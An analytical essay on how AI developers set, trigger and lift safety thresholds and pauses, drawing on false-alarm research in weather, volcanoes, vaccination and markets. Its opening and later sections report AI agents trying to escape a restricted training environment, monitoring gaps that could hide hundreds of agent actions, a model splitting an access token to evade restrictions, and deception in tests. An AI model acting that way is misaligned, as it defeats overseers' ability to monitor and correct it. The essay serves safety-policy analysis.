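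The evidence in the autumn was stronger, because teams of OpenAI's agents tried to escape from the restricted environment. They found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before training resumed. But The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company disclosed the restart on 23 October, three weeks after it happened. A day earlier, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had described several weaknesses they found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. A restart after a serious escape should wait for that verification.

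One restriction outlasted the pause: in November, OpenAI was still keeping frontier training off the live internet.

The companies' frameworks contain little about how to end a response once an alarm has passed. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the Preparedness Framework as committing OpenAI to pause development at the Critical level to give it time to work out safeguards. The framework itself calls for a halt until OpenAI has "specified" safeguards that meet a Critical standard. On its own, this wording would let the halt end when the company finishes writing the standard, though another section also requires the safeguards to be good enough during development. The framework has no procedure for moving a model to a lower level after new evidence.

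Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* said that the company "may remove or adjust" the safeguards on Claude Opus 4 if it concluded that the model had not passed the threshold. It did not set a date for deciding or specify the evidence needed. By July 2026, Anthropic had promised to maintain or improve those protections for models that could help with non-novel weapons. A provisional precaution has therefore become a standing commitment. This is sensible while the filters are cheap and models keep getting stronger, but a company could not afford to make a halt to training a standing commitment.

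In an older case, from February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 because people might use it to produce deceptive text. It released larger versions in stages and published the full model in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. Many researchers had mocked the original warning, but the worry about machine-written deception was reasonable, though premature. The staged release had little downside and gave OpenAI evidence for lifting the restriction.

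### Whether false alarms destroy trust

Officials often hesitate to raise an alarm because they fear that people will ignore the next one. Researchers have studied this closely for tornado warnings in the United States, about three quarters of which are false alarms.

Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, analysed casualties from American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004. After adjusting for other influences on the death toll, they found 12 to 29 percent more deaths in areas where the share of warnings that were false alarms was one standard deviation higher. They also concluded that the weather service could not save lives simply by issuing more or fewer warnings, because the benefit of catching more tornadoes would roughly cancel out the harm from additional false alarms.

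*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) reports a laboratory test of the effect. Volunteers repeatedly decided whether to salt a town's roads, with a large penalty if they did not salt and the temperature fell below freezing. A computer program advised them, and LeClerc and Joslyn varied how often its advice was a false alarm. Volunteers made worse decisions both when false alarms were very common and when they were very rare, presumably because a program that seldom gives false alarms also gives no warning on many risky nights. Reducing the rate slightly made no significant difference. Adding the probability of freezing to the forecast improved the volunteers' decisions and made them more willing to follow the advice.

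*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Jungkyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto, 2019), based on four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States, found that the actual share of false alarms in a person's county did not predict whether they took shelter. People also thought the warnings were more accurate than they were. An earlier study by Susan Cutter and Kirstin Dow of two hurricanes that threatened South Carolina in 1996 likewise found that the first unnecessary evacuation order had little influence on how people responded to the second. But a survey by Joseph Trainor and colleagues (2015) found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take protective action, even though they did not know their county's rate.

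The studies may disagree partly because they measure different things. Simmons and Sutter counted deaths, which matter more than survey answers, but areas with many false alarms may differ in ways that their analysis did not capture. Surveys record what people say they did or would do. The evidence suggests that false alarms can weaken the response, but that a few do not destroy trust.

AI companies have more reason than a weather service to worry about false alarms, because the same small group of staff sees every alarm. Companies should include a probability with each alarm, as the road-salting experiment suggests. If each alarm states a 10 percent chance of danger, staff have no reason to think the system is broken when nine out of ten turn out to be harmless.

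### Two volcanoes

In July 1976, the volcano La Soufrière on the French Caribbean island of Guadeloupe began to throw out steam and ash. Earthquakes became more frequent, and some scientists reported fresh volcanic glass in the ash, a sign of rising magma. Later analyses did not confirm this finding. Other scientists insisted at the time that there was no danger. On 15 August, the authorities began to evacuate about 73,000 people. No major eruption followed, and nobody died in the smaller ones.

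The evacuation lasted about three and a half months and badly damaged the island's economy. In November, an international committee of scientists reviewed the evidence, and the authorities let people return in December. The committee had no earlier position to defend, but it met three months after the evacuation began. With an agreed review after four weeks, people might have gone home sooner.

Thea Hincks and colleagues (2014) reconstructed the decision to evacuate in *Retrospective analysis of uncertain eruption precursors at La Soufrière volcano* and concluded that the evidence available at the time supported it. An eruption on the neighbouring island of Martinique had killed about 28,000 people in 1902, so evacuating was the right decision even though the alarm proved false.

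Nine years later, officials in Colombia had good warning that Nevado del Ruiz might erupt. The volcano had been restless for a year, and a map completed in October 1985 showed that mudflows could bury the town of Armero. Some people dismissed the map as alarmist. The volcano erupted shortly after 9 p.m. on 13 November, and the mud reached Armero about two and a half hours later. It killed more than 20,000 people, most of them in the town.

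In *The 1985 Nevado del Ruiz volcano catastrophe* (1990), the volcanologist Barry Voight concluded that the authorities waited until the last possible minute because they were unwilling to accept the economic or political consequences of an early evacuation or a false alarm. Warnings on the evening of the eruption did not reach most residents.

The authorities could have prepared people to walk to nearby high ground as soon as an eruption began, instead of emptying the town for months, as happened in Guadeloupe. Suppose there was only a 1 percent chance that mud would reach the town on a given night, but it would kill 20,000 people if it did. The expected loss would be 200 lives, which would easily justify an unnecessary night on a hillside. Fear of a false alarm is strongest when the only available response is drastic, so having a less disruptive response can prevent a missed alarm.

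### The swine flu vaccination of 1976

In early 1976, a new strain of influenza infected about 230 soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, and killed one. Experts thought it might resemble the virus that caused the 1918 pandemic. On 24 March, President Gerald Ford announced that the government would try to vaccinate every American. Vaccinations began in October, although the virus had not spread beyond the base. The government suspended them on 16 December because some of the more than 40 million people vaccinated had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a disorder that can cause paralysis. The vaccine caused roughly one additional case for every 100,000 people who received it.

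Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg reviewed the episode for the government in *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978). They criticized officials for deciding more in March than they had to and for doing nothing to prepare to reconsider the decision, but not for taking the virus seriously. Nobody had set out in advance what evidence would change the decision. The government had to order the vaccine early because manufacturing took months, but it could have waited until the summer to decide whether to vaccinate anyone. By then, the absence of new cases would have been a strong argument for keeping the vaccine in storage.

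At an early meeting, Russell Alexander, a professor of public health, had raised the possibility of stockpiling the vaccine. Neustadt and the historian Ernest May later named a question after him in *Thinking in Time* (1986): what new evidence would make you change your mind? A developer should answer this question on the day it activates a measure, because the people who ordered the measure will soon have reputations to protect.

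For an AI developer, building safeguards is like ordering the vaccine, and imposing them on users is like injecting it. A developer that makes the two decisions separately can prepare for a danger without having to treat an early warning as true.

### Two triggers that failed because of their design

In 2017, the World Bank issued $320 million in bonds to help poor countries fight epidemics. Investors received high interest, but would lose some or all of their money if an outbreak met every condition on a list. The conditions were objective so that nobody could argue about them. For Ebola, they included at least 250 deaths and at least 20 deaths in a second country. The epidemic that began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2018 killed more than 2,200 people, but very few outside that country, so the bonds paid nothing toward fighting it.

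For a coronavirus, the conditions included a 12-week wait from the start of the outbreak and a statistical test of whether cases were growing. The firm that checked the conditions confirmed on 17 April 2020 that Covid-19 had met them. By then, the world had more than two million confirmed cases. The payment, including money from related contracts, was about $196 million, or roughly $3 million for each of 64 countries.

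Any rule that requires several conditions at once is prone to missed alarms. If five independent conditions each have a 90 percent chance of holding when a response is needed, all five will hold in only 59 percent of those cases. A company has the same problem if it restricts a model only when the model passes four tests and outside experts also confirm the danger. It would do better to start less burdensome measures when any one condition holds and require all five only for more burdensome ones.

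A trigger in China's stock market may have caused the kind of sell-off it was meant to prevent. From 4 January 2016, a 5 percent move in the main share index halted trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 percent move closed the market for the day. The index hit both limits on the first day. On 7 January, it fell 5 percent within 15 minutes of opening. When trading resumed, investors sold so quickly that the market closed within minutes. The regulator suspended the rule that night and blamed a "magnet effect", in which investors who expect a halt rush to sell while they still can.

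The currency was also falling, and a ban on sales by large shareholders was about to expire, so prices would probably have dropped anyway. But *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Hui Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows that in a theoretical market, a halt can make prices more volatile as they approach the limit and more likely to reach it. The Chinese limits were also very close together, whereas American exchanges halt trading at falls of 7 and 13 percent and close at 20.

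A capability threshold could also have a magnet effect. If a company expects its next assessment to stop a training run, the team has a reason to finish the run before the assessment, and customers have a reason to download an open model while they can. The company can reduce these incentives by applying the safeguards to every model trained since its last clear test result and by running some assessments without notice.

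### Finding and learning from missed alarms

A company notices every false alarm because it interrupts work, but it may learn of a missed alarm only if the danger causes visible harm. A record of past alarms will therefore make a trigger look more oversensitive than it is. Managers who rely on the record will tend to raise the threshold, which causes more misses.

A company can look for missed alarms by staging the dangers its triggers are meant to detect. It can train a model to hide a known ability, or have staff imitate an agent escaping its controls, and check whether the trigger fires. Airports test baggage screening the same way, using fake weapons.

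After its monitoring misses a real incident, a company can replay the recorded events through the improved system, as OpenAI did with the Hugging Face attack. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that, in the replay, the new monitoring raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped from their sandbox. But a system that raised an alert every half hour would also pass this test, so the company should replay records from ordinary weeks as well and count the false alarms.

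OpenAI's tests had also missed the long-running model's tendency to get around restrictions before the failures occurred, and the company turned the incidents into new tests. These are useful as long as they cover more than the exact incidents, because a model that no longer splits an access token in two might still hide it another way.

### Thresholds redrawn as models approach them

A developer can also avoid an alarm by changing the condition that would set it off. Critics say developers tend to discover that a threshold was badly worded just as their models approach it. Developers answer that the early definitions were wrong. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic recalled that language models were essentially chat interfaces in September 2023, whereas now they can browse the web, run code and use computers. It had chosen its original threshold for self-replication partly as a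 placeholder while it learned more about the danger.

Some critics have proposed "retroactive" if-then commitments. Companies would ask what commitments a cautious person would have written in about 2020 and act as if they had made them. Such a person might have called for a pause if AI systems showed what looked like deception. AI systems have since done this in tests, so that commitment would require companies to stop development until safety researchers agreed on the right safeguards and the companies put them in place.

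The policies that companies published in 2023 are a better record of what they once thought dangerous than a commitment imagined now as if written in 2020, since nobody has to guess at the wording. The imagined commitment is attractive because someone writing in 2020 would have had no product waiting and would not have grown used to behaviour that once seemed alarming. But the people imagining it know what has happened since, so they can choose conditions that models have already met. The proposed stand-down rule is also weak, because safety researchers disagree about a great deal and a pause that lasts until they agree might never end.

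Anthropic's May 2026 change to its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons is harder to judge than either side suggests. The threshold previously concerned significant help to a team, and now requires a model to stand in for a leading specialist. Anthropic said the new wording better tracks the danger it worries about.

Suppose a model saves such a team a year of work, but the team still needs a specialist to design the weapon. The old wording would probably cover this model, but the new wording would not. Now suppose a model replaces the specialist, but for a weapon that would do about as much damage as Covid-19. Only the new wording would cover this model, because the old wording required far more damage than that. The change therefore raises the amount of help a model must provide to cross the threshold, but lowers the amount of damage the weapon must do.

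*RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record by the policy-tracking service ConductAtlas, quotes Anthropic's explanation of the change from the Claude Opus 4.8 documentation. Anthropic called the change a clarification and believed that its earlier arguments that models had not crossed the old threshold would also apply to the new one. ConductAtlas points out that Anthropic made this judgment alone and reused the old arguments without repeating the analyses. Anthropic's reassurance also covers only past models that were below the old threshold, whereas the important case is a future model that would cross the old threshold but not the new one.

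### A test for telling correction from evasion

The most informative test of a change to a trigger's wording is to apply the old and new versions to the same models and publish both results. If the results agree, the change has had no effect yet and people can discuss its merits calmly. If a model meets the old definition but not the new one, the old safeguards should stay until someone outside the company accepts the reason for the change. That reason has to be an error in the old definition, such as wrongly including a harmless case. The cost of the safeguards and the behaviour of rivals may justify an exception, but they do not show that the definition was wrong.

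A change to a threshold deserves more trust if the company made it before anyone had seen a model's results. The company also deserves more trust if it sometimes makes its thresholds easier to cross, rather than only ever harder.

| Change | Effect | Developer's reason | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2025: dropped its promise to define tests for the next safety level before developing a model at the current one | Weaker promise | Dangerous abilities do not fall into neat levels | Less than two months before it first applied level 3 protections |
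| OpenAI, April 2025: dropped the low and medium levels | Fewer steps below High | Those levels had played no practical part in its work | Three months before it first treated a model as High in biology |
| Anthropic, May 2026: novel weapons | Harder to cross in one respect, easier in another | Better match with the danger | After its tests in biology had become ambiguous |
| Anthropic, July 2026: automated research | Harder to cross | Steady progress need not lead to runaway progress | Four months before METR reported that AI had nearly doubled the pace |

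The first change looks most like evasion. Anthropic gave a plausible reason for it, but could have kept the duty and applied it to each dangerous ability separately. Instead, it promised to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards, which does not guarantee that the next tests will exist in time.

When OpenAI removed the lower levels from its framework, no dangerous model lost its safeguards. But *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critical commentary, argues that those levels had helped people think about how capable different models were. Without them, outsiders have fewer ways to tell when a model is approaching High.

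The May 2026 change looks more like a correction, because it gives evaluators something definite to test and does not consistently favour the company. Anthropic could strengthen that impression by reporting for a year or two whether each new model would have crossed the old threshold. The July change has a specific and reasonable explanation, but it deserves the same reporting because it makes the threshold harder to cross and models were already getting close to it.

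In 2025, OpenAI expected to update its framework before any model reached the Critical level, but Astra reached that level before the update. OpenAI was right to apply the existing definition rather than wait for the new one. The new version will be out soon, and OpenAI should then publish Astra's level under both definitions and explain any difference.
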